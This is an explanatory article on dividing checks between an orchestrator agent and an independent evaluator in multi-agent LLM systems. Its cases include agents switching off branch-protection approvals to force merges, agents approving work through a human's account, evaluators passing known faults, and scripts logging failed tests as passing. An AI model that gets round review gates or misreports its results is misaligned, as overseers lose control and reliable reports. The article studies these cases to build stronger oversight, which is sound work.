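# Dividing Checks Between an Orchestrator and an Independent Evaluator in Multi-Agent Systems

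## The roles, the five phases and the reason for separating them

In a multi-agent system, several AI agents share one job. Usually one agent splits the job into parts, assigns them to the others and combines the results. Someone also has to check the plan, the access each agent gets, the separate pieces of work, the combined result and the finished product. The coordinating agent can make many of these checks well because it knows the plan and reads every report, but it should not make the others because it would be judging its own plan.

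### The roles

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) defines an AI agent as an AI system that observes an environment and acts on it, often in pursuit of a set goal. The agents discussed here run on large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots. Software around the model supplies tools, memory and a way to exchange messages. *Building effective agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, describes such agents as little more than models using tools in a loop. For example, a coding agent might open a file, change a line, run the tests, read the error and try again.

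An **orchestrator** is the agent that splits a job into parts, assigns them, tracks them and combines the results. A **worker** is an agent that carries out one assigned part. *Workflow for orchestration*, from Amazon's cloud-computing arm AWS, compares the arrangement to a human team with a project manager, developers and reviewers. Unlike simpler automation, an orchestrator works out the subtasks from each request, as Anthropic points out, rather than following a list fixed in advance. This matters a good deal for checking, because each job brings a new plan that a person may not have read.

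An **evaluator** is the person, agent or program that decides whether work meets the criteria, and that neither planned nor produced the work. This definition is stricter than some common usage. In the "evaluator-optimizer" pattern that Anthropic describes, one model call writes a draft and another criticises it, in repeated rounds. That pattern doesn't specify who writes the criteria or who makes the final decision, and the stricter definition depends on both. The **operator** is the person or team that runs the system, receives the evaluator's decision, and appoints the evaluator so that the orchestrator doesn't choose its own.

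### An example, and what happens in each phase

In this invented example, a web application needs a CSV export that only authorised users may download. The evaluator sets 12 acceptance criteria. The orchestrator issues three tickets: the database query that fetches the records, the download endpoint and the permission check.

In the first phase, *decompose*, the orchestrator splits the request into parts small enough for one worker each and records which parts depend on others. The evaluator's criteria also belong in this phase, because criteria written after the work tend to describe whatever was produced.

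In the *delegate* phase, each part goes to a worker as a ticket, a work order that states one task and its exact permissions, limits and outputs. The ticket for the database query could let its worker read the table layout and some made-up test records, but not live customer data.

During the *execute* phase, each worker does its part in a workspace, which is the set of files, processes, credentials and network access it can use. The worker then returns an artifact, a concrete output such as a file or a patch (a set of code changes).

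During *merge*, the orchestrator combines the three patches into one candidate, the set of changes it submits for acceptance. This can introduce faults that no worker made alone. For example, if the endpoint never calls the permission check, all three parts may still pass their own tests, but anyone who knows the address can download the file.

In the last phase, *accept*, the evaluator tests the candidate against the 12 criteria in a fresh environment that the orchestrator and the workers cannot reach. It then records a verdict, accept or reject, for that exact candidate. If the verdict is reject, the work goes back to an earlier phase, sometimes to the plan.

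This five-phase division is an organising scheme based on engineering judgment, as there was no settled standard to borrow. In July 2025, Reid and colleagues found emerging principles for governing multi-agent systems but no established standards. A year later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) still described practice around these systems as a matter of ongoing research.

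Other papers divide the work differently. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses eight phases, with separate ones for recovery and for later audit. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) adds one role to write the workers' instructions and another to summarise their reports, and its orchestrator sends out the verifier. That orchestrator may stop once a verifier has confirmed the answer or when it finds no further route to new evidence, so a run can end without confirmation. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses "orchestrator" to mean an ordinary program with fixed rules, which coordinates six LLM roles and computes every verdict itself. The LLM roles can propose claims and checks or audit the evidence, but none of them can award a pass.

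### Git and containers

Two common software development tools come up throughout the later phases. The first is git, a program that keeps the history of a set of files. A *commit* is a recorded snapshot of the files, with an author, a message and a link to the commit before it. Git computes each commit's identifier from its content, so changing a single character changes the identifier. An identifier computed this way is called a *digest*. A *branch* is a named line of commits on which someone can work without disturbing anyone else.

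In the example, all three workers start their branches from the same commit, the baseline, which records the state of the files before any worker changes them. A *merge* combines the branches. Git automatically combines edits to different places and stops for a decision when two branches have changed the same lines. Because git compares only the text, a merge without conflicts is not evidence that the parts work together. For example, git would not flag the endpoint that never calls the permission check.

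The second tool is the container, which runs a program with its own view of the file system, processes and network. Each container starts from a stored template, called an *image*, so an operator can start an identical container for each worker and delete them all afterwards. Containers isolate workers less strongly than separate machines do, because ordinary containers on one computer share the core of its operating system. Whoever starts a container can also weaken its isolation, for instance by connecting a shared folder or passing in a password. If two workers in separate containers can both write to the same folder, each can still alter the other's work there.

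### How one mistake gets through all five phases

Suppose there is no evaluator, and the orchestrator takes "only authorised users" to mean "only users who have logged in". The plan and the ticket then specify a login check. The worker builds it, along with a test that a visitor who has not logged in gets no file, and the test passes. The three parts merge cleanly because they all follow the same reading. At the end the orchestrator finds that the product matches the plan and reports the feature finished, although every customer with an account can now download everyone's records.

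The first step in this story was wrong, and each later step followed correctly from the one before it. The process lacked a comparison of the product with the original request by somebody who had not already decided what the request meant.

The best measured support for the worry comes from Wang and colleagues, who traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the earliest fault that led to each failure. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was two-thirds of the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one verifier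 noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Having a checker did not always help, partly because some errors occurred earlier, when the manager agent handed out the task. In 10 runs, the manager gave its group a garbled or substituted task, so the agents doing the work never saw the real question. Wang and colleagues labelled 44 runs as cases of incorrect verification, and 6 of these began with this kind of corrupted handoff. A checker that receives the task only from the orchestrator can approve a good answer to the wrong question.

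The same paper estimates that an independent judge reading the unused evidence would have reached the failure in 74% of runs, and a task contract fixed at the start in 67%. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs, mostly because the fault lay in the plan, the brief or a stopping rule, and a restart would repeat it. These estimates are judgments based on logs, since nobody re-ran the systems with the remedies in place. An LLM annotated the runs, which came from collections published in 2025, and no human checked the new records. It placed the fault within one step of an earlier human label in 52 of 88 runs, which is decent but not close agreement. The broad pattern of early faults and ignored evidence is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

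Errors also collect at the orchestrator because it usually writes last. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three "deep research" systems, in which agents search the web and write a report with citations. They traced errors in the final reports to the agent that introduced them. The orchestrator accounted for 84.7% of these errors in one system, 52.6% in another and 100% in the third. Yet in the first two it was among the more careful agents, with mistakes in 30.9% and 16.8% of the sentences the authors sampled from it. (The researcher agent in the first system made mistakes in 70.8%.)

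Some of this is an effect of the scoring, which blamed the orchestrator for repeating claims that had reached it without a source. Most of its errors in those two systems concerned citations rather than invented facts. But an agent with the power to approve work should catch missing sources. Hirsch and colleagues also found errors that began with other agents, as when a searcher made up a claim and both the researcher and the orchestrator passed it on unchanged. A one-sentence instruction not to use uncited information reduced the orchestrator's share in the first system from 84.7% to 77.0%, so better prompting helps somewhat. These percentages should not be applied to software, because code has tests and research reports mostly do not, but the orchestrator is the last agent in the chain in both cases.

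*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that unverified work comes to look verified because orchestrators implement "coordination contracts" and not "verification contracts". The orchestrator confirms that a worker followed the protocol, has no open tasks and has declared itself done, but none of this shows that the output is correct. Later steps then treat the declaration as a test result. In one of the paper's sketches, a validation step accepts any report that contains the words "tests: pass", even if no test ran.

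Romanchuk and Bondar argue, using schematic examples rather than an experiment, that naming a separate approver is not enough to ensure proper review. Let *G* be the rate at which decisions arrive for approval and *H* the rate at which a reviewer can properly examine them. While *G* is no greater than *H*, the reviewer can examine each decision properly. Once *G* exceeds *H* by a large enough factor, reviewers start to approve decisions because automated checks have passed, and they have the authority to approve without understanding what they are approving. Romanchuk and Bondar have human reviewers in mind. An AI evaluator reads faster, but it also works within a budget, and it needs access to the work itself, not only to a status line.

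### Least privilege and separation of duty

Computer security had remedies for this kind of trouble long before LLMs. In a 1974 article, Jerome Saltzer listed five design principles that he saw in Multics, an early computer system with many simultaneous users. The following year, as *Security Design Principles* (2012) recounts, he and Michael Schroeder expanded the article into a tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The tutorial set out *least privilege*, the principle that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. An airline's booking clerk, for example, can reserve a seat for a named passenger but cannot print the list of everyone on the flight.

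Saltzer and Schroeder gave two reasons for narrow access. It limits the damage from an accident or error, and it shortens the investigation afterwards, because only the programs that held a privilege can have misused it. If the worker on the permission check had no write access to the database, nobody needs to ask whether it corrupted the records. The word "ticket" also has a precedent in their paper, where they define a "capability" as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to use a particular object.

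Casper and Mindermann still list the principle first among ten for managing the risks of AI agents, which, unlike earlier generative models, can act on the systems they connect to. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on such agents with five partner agencies in May. The risks listed in its notice include privilege escalation, where a program gains more access than anyone intended, and accountability gaps.

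Least privilege does not, however, stop an agent from approving its own work using only the access its job requires. Preventing that requires *separation of duty*, which David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney brought into computer security in a 1987 paper on military and commercial security policy. Military policies at the time dealt mainly with secrecy, while businesses cared more about whether their records were correct. Businesses had long protected those records by dividing sensitive operations into steps assigned to different people. For example, the employee who orders office chairs does not also approve the payment for them.

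The paper soon led four organisations to sponsor a meeting in October 1987, which the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes. Saltzer and Schroeder had already listed a closely related rule, that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one if different people hold the keys. In a multi-agent system, the orchestrator is like the person who orders the chairs, and the evaluator is like the person who approves the payment.

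Clark and Wilson knew that two employees could defeat their rule by colluding. AI agents can defeat it without any agreement to cheat. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models can fail on the same inputs, and that agents may reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. An evaluator running on the same model as the orchestrator could well repeat its misreading of "authorised" as "logged in".

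## Which role checks what in each phase

An orchestrator already tracks which workers have reported back, which tasks are still open and whether the promised files exist. These checks enforce what Romanchuk and Bondar call a coordination contract, not a verification contract, which would require the output to be right. In one of their sketches, a program treats a session as complete if the output contains the word "COMPLETE", no task remains open and the agent has confirmed completion at least twice. In the CSV export example, the worker assigned to the permission check could meet all these conditions with a login check that lets every customer in.

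AI Engineer's *Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide for developers, separates sending a request, receiving it, agreeing to do the work, reporting completion and accepting the result. Messages between agents can establish the first four, but someone has to open the file and test it before accepting the result.

### The responsibility table

The orchestrator gets the checks that require knowledge of the plan, and the evaluator gets those that require distance from it.

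| Phase | Orchestrator checks | Evaluator checks | Evaluator cannot write | Record left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decompose | Parts are small enough and dependencies are known | Plan covers the original request | The plan | Criteria, dated before work starts |
| Delegate | Each ticket matches the plan | No ticket grants unneeded access | Tickets and permissions | Each ticket as issued |
| Execute | Each worker returned what its ticket asked for | Returned artifacts pass tests the worker did not write | Workers' files | Digest and test results for each artifact |
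| Merge | Parts fit together and conflicts are settled | Every change traces back to a ticket | The merged branch | Digests of baseline, parts and candidate |
| Accept | Candidate is complete and ready to submit | Candidate meets every criterion | The candidate | Verdict, with digest and result per criterion |

In turn, neither the orchestrator nor a worker can write the criteria, the evaluator's tests or the verdict. The table as a whole is engineering judgment. It follows from four rules, some of which have much better support than others.

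### The four rules, each against a case

*Nobody approves their own work.* This is separation of duty again, and it is why the table has a separate column for each role and a column for what the evaluator cannot write. If the evaluator repaired the download endpoint, its next verdict would cover its own code. For this reason, the verifier in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) demonstrates defects but never fixes them.

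A team can comply with this rule formally while breaking it in practice. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) covers twelve weeks of development at a London fintech startup, where Manji was technical lead and ran many coding agents through one personal account on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Company policy required approval from an account other than the author's before a change could enter the main branch. From 3 October 2026, all 263 merges in the study complied. In 71 of them, the only approval came from an agent using the lead's account, and in 57 of those the change also carried markers of agent authorship. For some of these approvals the agent relayed Manji's decision, and for others it made the decision itself, but nobody recorded which. The rule therefore has to apply to whoever decides to approve a change, regardless of which account submits the approval.

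*The agent that sets the criteria does not do the work.* An independent approver is little help if it has only the worker's own tests. Sion and April compared a builder agent's tests with a separate verifier's on three small software services, using 46 planted faults, each a single local edit to a correct program. The builder wrote tests alongside its code. The verifier started from a fresh context, wrote tests from the specification before seeing the code, and added more after reading it. Over five runs per service, the builder's tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average and the verifier's caught 95.4%. Most faults were easy enough that both did equally well, but the verifier's tests did better on 11 and the builder's on only 1.

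The builder's programs were all correct, so the difference came entirely from what it had thought to test. In one service, a key that prevents double payments has to belong to the user. The builder got this right but never tested it, so its tests would have missed a later edit that tied the key to a single login session. Besides being independent, the verifier used about 126,000 extra tokens (word fragments) per run and could see faulty variants that its first tests had missed, so part of the gain may just come from extra effort.

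Writing criteria first also exposed ambiguities. Verifiers working from the specification alone raised at least one open question in 91% of runs. But none asked whether an administrator may read everyone's documents, which is similar to asking who counts as "authorised" in the export example.

*A verdict names one exact artifact.* Otherwise an approval can carry over to work that nobody examined. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* applies the same rule to automated tests, which must pass on the latest commit. At Manji's startup, commits made after approval cancelled the approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests (proposals to merge one branch into another).

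On 14 October an orchestrator agent merged seven pull requests, each built on the one below, in 58 seconds. Every merge changed the next pull request down, so six went through on approvals of older revisions. Their tests started 8 to 11 minutes after the merge, and all six passed. GitHub cancelled stale approvals only on protected branches, and the startup's policy did not cover these working branches. An engineer approved the combined change again before it reached the main branch, and only that last approval matters for the table's accept row. Re-approval can be repetitive, and one engineer said that re-approving an unchanged set of edits took "close to zero effort" and added little. Even when the edits are unchanged, the tests need to run again, because a clean merge can break working code.

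*A missing check counts as a failure.* GitHub, however, counts a required check as successful if its status is "skipped" or "neutral". If one job fails, GitHub skips the jobs that depend on it, and a skipped job may not block the merge. Manji describes a related accident, in which a merge script read a summary status instead of the required test and logged four changes as passing. Three had failed the test, and no test run had started for the fourth before the merge. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) includes the rule in its acceptance formula. Every mandatory check must pass before the quality score counts, so a high score cannot make up for missing evidence.

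This rule has the weakest support of the four and an obvious drawback, because a faulty checker can block correct work. In *IACDM* (2026), a development method with enforced stages, a gate could not read the test output, so it blocked four projects whose tests had passed. Sion and April's own test software could not run certain tests properly and counted them as failures. The release gate blocked 14 of 15 correct programs before they fixed this fault and 8 afterward.

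*Bounded Loops* (2026) offers a sensible refinement with three verdicts: pass, reject and incapacity. An empty or malformed file from a worker is a reject, because it is evidence about the work. Incapacity covers only a badly formed call to the gate, or a missing or unreadable reference file that belongs to the gate. Neither verdict should let the candidate through, but a reject goes back to the worker, whereas incapacity means the operator needs to repair the checker.

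### When output outgrows the capacity to check

All four rules assume that the evaluator has time to check. Romanchuk and Bondar consider what happens when it does not. They distinguish *authority*, the formal right to put a decision into effect, from *capacity*, the ability to work out in the time available what the decision does and how it could go wrong. A "responsibility vacuum" exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both authority and capacity.

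When decisions arrive much faster than a reviewer can examine them, the reviewer still has authority over them but can't review them properly. Adding more automated checks arguably makes this worse, because a busy reviewer reads the easiest signals first and the checks add more of those. Better tools or training only raise the rate of decisions at which this happens. An organisation has to limit output, make somebody responsible for whole batches or systems, or let the system decide and accept the liability.

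All of this rests on reasoning rather than data. Romanchuk and Bondar don't estimate how far output must exceed capacity before review fails, and they state that their conclusion needs no empirical validation given their assumptions. Their main point is hard to dispute, since any fixed capacity can be overwhelmed, but an operator can't use it to judge whether the limit is near. The claim that extra checks make people read less does need data, because it is a prediction about behaviour.

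The available data is only suggestive. Anthropic reports that its merges per day grew more than tenfold. At Manji's startup, merges rose from 45 to 129 a week, and one of the two engineers described leaving line-by-line reading to review agents. That engineer still tested the agents' findings against real data, so the approval was more than a formality. Manji had no measure of reviewers' hours, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out more generally that requiring human approval doesn't show how closely the human checks the work.

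An operator should set the number of workers by how much work the evaluator can examine, not by how many workers the orchestrator can keep busy. If time runs short, the evaluator can do fewer checks on individual artifacts during execution, because the accept phase tests the combined result anyway.

### Who looks after the whole result

Adding a reviewer for every part did not work reliably in the best experiment on the question. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. In each software team, a project manager split the task into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

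In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on this data, so the agents had to choose. Teams made choices that were worse for patients, with their programs catching fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap in the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points with the model Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and only about 5 and 1 with the two remaining models.

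Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. An LLM read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had run the assembled program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these three things less often, which accounted for 84% of the average gap. That percentage is a statistical association, because the experimenters randomly assigned the team structures but not the behaviours.

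The remedies tested had very different effects. Averaged over the five models, naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points over the ordinary team. Having the manager publish a safety specification before dividing the task raised it by 15, and doing both raised it by 32. The single agent's advantage over the ordinary team was 24 points, so either remedy with a safety lead closed the average gap. Requiring a reviewer to approve each module did not close it, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible.

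The results were weaker in the other tests. When the agents built a news recommender, where safety meant leaving out misinformation, the gap was between 3 and 17 points. A lead alone made no clear difference, the specification added about 5 points, and the two together added 8 or 9. Diffusion of responsibility explained little of that gap. In a third set of tests, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. When Opus 4.1 teams had an ethics lead from outside the chain of command, another LLM scored their proposals above the single agent's. All the models came from one company, and every test compared teams with a single agent's choice rather than with a correct answer.

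The safety lead in the software tasks was a coder appointed by the manager, and it could rewrite the code it was judging, so it was not an evaluator in this scheme. The study therefore supports giving one agent ownership of the combined result, but provides little evidence about independence. In the export example, the orchestrator should send every worker the rule on who may download the file and assign one worker to try the whole feature during the merge. The evaluator would still test the candidate afterwards.

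### Whom the evaluator reports to

An evaluator that the orchestrator calls is the cheapest arrangement, and it can improve the work considerably. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added a separate critic to seven coding models. The critic started with a fresh context, ran its own checks and returned its findings for the coding agent to act on. Depending on the design, average accuracy on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, rose by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points at 1.13 to 1.25 times the original cost. The surrounding software called this critic every time. An orchestrator that makes the call itself could skip it, word the question to suit its plan or stop after a favourable answer. In either case, the worker can ignore the evaluator's findings, so they are advice rather than a verdict.

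An evaluator that reports to the operator avoids this. Sion and April adapt the idea from an engineering standard for independent verification and call it managerial independence, meaning that the builder's control loop does not start, configure or end the verifier. This arrangement costs more and can hold up the job while the verifier works. The support for it comes from established practice for critical software, since their experiment did not compare reporting lines.

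The remaining option is to have a fixed program decide whether work can proceed. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, the program that computes verdicts also keeps the candidate's own account of its work from the role that writes the final task contract. In *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), the program's verdict is binding, so the agent cannot continue past a rejection. In a small pilot on multi-step questions, two versions of the system without verification answered none of ten questions before hitting a limit, while a version with verification answered eight and declined the other two. Simple fixed checks, which cost nothing to run, made eight of the nine corrections.

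However, a program can only test what somebody has written down. Some of the gates in *IACDM* checked only whether the agent had marked a criterion as met, so an agent could pass them just by marking it. A program can check that all 12 export criteria have results for the right digest, but it can't determine whether "authorised" means what the customer intended.

The best arrangement combines the last two. The evaluator reports to the operator and supplies the judgments, while a fixed program checks that every required result is present and blocks the merge if any is missing. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes a similar design that collects evidence where the agent works but places the decision on the delivery platform, outside the agent's reach. The paper does not report the design in operation. The orchestrator can still call any number of critics to improve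 the work before submitting it.

Operators should also confirm that the gate can block work. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), which examined the documentation of coding-agent products, lists four review features, including Cursor's Bugbot and Devin Review, that run automatically but do not block anything.

### Overriding a verdict

Some verdicts will be wrong. In the retail tasks of *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a final verifier rejected 61% of the invalid results but also 17% of the correct ones. So the operator should be able to override verdicts, but only through a named person who did not produce the work. No one else should have this power. The orchestrator can request an override and give reasons, but it cannot grant one or hold credentials that would let it switch off the gate.

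Manji's startup shows what happens otherwise. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. Over the next two days, under a recorded emergency, scripts repeatedly lifted enforcement for one merge at a time and then restored it. Agents made every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts. Of the 17 merges that broke the policy in this period, 13 were approved afterwards and 4 never were. GitHub's settings page showed only the current state, so Manji had to reconstruct the history from transcripts and a log that agents had helped write.

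An override should therefore leave the original verdict in place and add a separate entry. The entry gives the candidate's digest, the criteria it failed, the person who decided, the reason and the time. That person makes the entry through an account no agent can use, because a record that an agent can write is not independent evidence of a human decision. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that reviewers of AI-written changes particularly valued clear statements of ownership, though it recorded their opinions and not their behaviour.

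One engineer at the startup approved two changes on the condition that a fix would follow, but GitHub recorded ordinary approvals and both changes were merged without the fix. So if the export may ship only after someone corrects the permission check, the verdict is reject until that happens. If the operator decides to ship anyway, the override entry lists the missing correction as an open task with a named owner. Manji recommends separate agent identities and a log of every change to the gate, but had not yet tried either when the study ended.

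## Choosing an evaluator and deciding how independent it must be

An evaluator that reports to the operator and has no write access to the candidate can still wrongly approve the login check if it interprets "authorised" the same way the orchestrator did. The reporting line only protects the evaluator from pressure. Whether the evaluator catches the mistake depends on what it has read, what it can test and which errors it is prone to.

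### Five kinds of independence

*Context* is the text a model can use when it answers. An agent that reviews its work in the same session still has its earlier reasoning in context, so it tends to agree with that reasoning. *Sequential subagents*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, recommends giving a fresh session only the changed lines and asking for findings. The fresh session is no more capable, but it is less likely to favor the original decisions because its context doesn't include the reasoning behind them.

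The choice of model matters because a fresh session of the same model has the same training and will tend to accept the same claims. GitLab, which makes software for hosting and reviewing code, therefore suggests using a separate model, or at least a separate session without access to the author's reasoning.

*Tools* determine what an evaluator can find out for itself. If it can run the application, it can log in as an ordinary customer and try to download the CSV export, rather than having to infer from the code what the export does.

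The *information source* is where the evaluator learns what the task was. According to the UT Austin slides, source links, qualifiers and open questions disappear first when one agent summarises for another. An agent could easily summarise "Only authorised users may download the file" as "add a login check", so the operator should send the original request directly to the evaluator.

The fifth kind is the *reporting line*, meaning who can start, instruct or stop the evaluator. In the export example, the information source matters most because the mistake was a misreading of the request. Fixing the information source or the context also takes very little work, whereas a second model requires another supplier and more setup.

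### What NASA asks for

Large engineering projects use a much older version of this arrangement, called independent verification and validation (IV&V). NASA's *IV&V Services Overview* explains that verification checks whether the team is building the product correctly, while validation checks whether it is building the right product. The login check would pass verification against its ticket but fail validation.

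NASA takes its definition of independence from the IEEE, the engineering association that publishes the IEEE 1012 standard for verification and validation. Technical independence means the reviewers took no part in development and form their own view of the system. Managerial independence means they report to a separate chain of command and choose what to test, how and when. Financial independence means the developer does not control their budget.

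Separate context, models, tools and information sources contribute to technical independence, and the reporting line corresponds to managerial independence. None of these five provides financial independence, which an agent system also needs. If the orchestrator controls a shared token budget, it can leave too little for review by letting the workers run long. The operator should set aside the evaluator's budget before work starts. In a 1993 review of Space Shuttle software, the National Academies described similar pressure on human managers, who may cut independent review when deadlines and budgets are tight. They advised widening the review when an undiscovered error would be expensive, whatever the review costs.

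NASA's *SWE-141*, which makes IV&V compulsory for some projects, requires more independence than most AI teams could manage. The reviewing organisation can't be part of a company associated with the developer, and there must be no actual or perceived conflict of interest. By analogy, a worker and an evaluator could not run on models from the same AI company. But NASA requires this only where failure would be very serious, as in human spaceflight, projects above $1 billion and some cheaper missions with high-priority payloads. IEEE (2024) also varies its requirements by "integrity level", which broadly reflects how much depends on the system working.

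### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of a three-agent system in which its model Claude built whole applications over several hours. The engineer reported that agents asked to grade their own work praised it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no test returns a pass or fail, but agents also showed poor judgment on tasks with checkable results.

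The engineer began with web page design, using one agent to generate pages and another to grade them. Both received the same four criteria: design quality, originality, craft and functionality. The engineer calibrated the evaluator using examples with detailed scores, and gave it a browser so it could use each page before grading it. Over 5 to 15 rounds, scores generally rose and then levelled off, though the engineer sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one. The criteria also affected the designs in unplanned ways, such as when a phrase about "museum quality" pushed pages towards a particular look.

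For full applications, a planner expanded a prompt of one to four sentences into a product specification, and the generator built one feature at a time. Before each feature, the generator proposed to the evaluator what it would build and how to verify it, and the two negotiated until they agreed. The agreement for a game's level editor had 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running application and checked its database. If any criterion scored below its threshold, the feature went back to the generator.

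The engineer asked both this system and a single agent to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's version looked right at first, but the characters in the game didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent version had a working game, though the physics were rough and one wall was too high to jump. It cost over 20 times as much as the single agent's version.

That multiple includes more than the cost of the evaluator. The planner had turned one sentence into 16 features, so the generator was building a much larger product, and one run on each side isn't enough to separate the evaluator's contribution from the planner's. The critic that Zhang and colleagues added to coding models raised costs by at most a quarter.

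In early runs, the evaluator found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work anyway. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The engineer read its logs, identified judgments that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. It took several rounds of this before the grading was reasonable, and even then the evaluator missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features. Anthropic still found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

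An evaluator is less able to overlook a failure if a fixed program rejects the work whenever the evaluator marks a criterion as failed. The evaluator could still record a failure as a pass, so someone has to keep reading a sample of its logs.

The first version ran on Claude Opus 4.5. With the newer Opus 4.6, the engineer stopped dividing the work into separate features and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The new model handled many tasks reliably by itself, which made the evaluator "unnecessary overhead" for those tasks. The evaluator still helped with harder parts. In a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, a round later, that the record button captured no sound.

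This evaluator had its own context and tools, but it used the same model as the generator, worked from the planner's specification and negotiated its criteria with the agent it was grading. If the planner had misread the original prompt, the evaluator would probably have approved the result.

### Whether models favour their own work

An evaluator that uses the same model as the worker may also be biased towards the worker's output. This bias is hard to measure because a model that rates its own answers highly may have written better ones. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses this confusion of bias with quality. One solution is to compare a model's ranking of its own answer with other models' rankings of the same answer.

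*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model ranked its own medical answers higher than the outside judges did. Even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. The judges therefore seem to prefer something about the answers themselves, so an operator gains little by anonymising the candidate.

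Other tests mostly find the same bias, but its size varies. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which simulated customer complaints, all four judges gave their largest advantage to models from their own family, meaning the same developer's line. The effect was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and much smaller for GPT-5. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that every model it tested as a judge of combined images and text favored its own outputs, and that related Qwen models showed some preference for each other's.

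Judges don't always favour models from their own family. When models judged feedback on short stories in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama favoured their own families by 3.8% and 2.6%, but Qwen was 2.8% harsher on its own. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark with leading models as judges, found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own family.

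None of these judges ran a program and checked it against written criteria, a task that leaves less room for preference than ranking two pieces of prose. The bias is probably small for the export's 12 criteria. A model from another family is the safer choice when the verdict depends on judgment, such as whether an error message is clear.

### Shared blind spots

Using a different model helps less if models make the same mistakes, and they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that two models both answered wrongly. In one multiple-choice dataset, each question had three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time, but the models chose the same wrong answer substantially more often. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. It was also higher between more accurate models, so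 the two best models available may be a poor pair of checkers.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken voting. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

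A reviewer who finds a fault in software can often demonstrate it. If one of five reviewers shows that a customer can download another customer's records, the other four votes don't matter. Evaluators should therefore submit failing tests where they can, and one confirmed failure should be enough to reject the work.

The cost of shared errors is easy to calculate. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss the same fault 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If the errors are correlated, the formula has a second term:

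P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the miss rate and *r* is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With *p* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, the chance that both reviewers miss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times the 4% for independent reviewers.

| Correlation | Faults both reviewers miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
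|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

A weaker reviewer can therefore be the better choice for the second check. If the first reviewer misses 20% of faults and the second misses half, independently of the first, then 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of faults get past both. With a second reviewer that misses far fewer faults, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, 12% get past both.

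The 0.5 is only an illustration. The 87% from the Colombian test can't replace it because the formula requires the rate at which the models fail together, and the 87% describes which wrong answer they gave once they had failed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that combines the two. Each model answers a question five times, which gives 25 pairings of one model's answer with the other's. The measure divides the number of pairings in which both give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. For example, if one model gives a wrong answer three times, the other gives the same wrong answer twice, and all their remaining answers are right, the result is 6/19, or about 32%.

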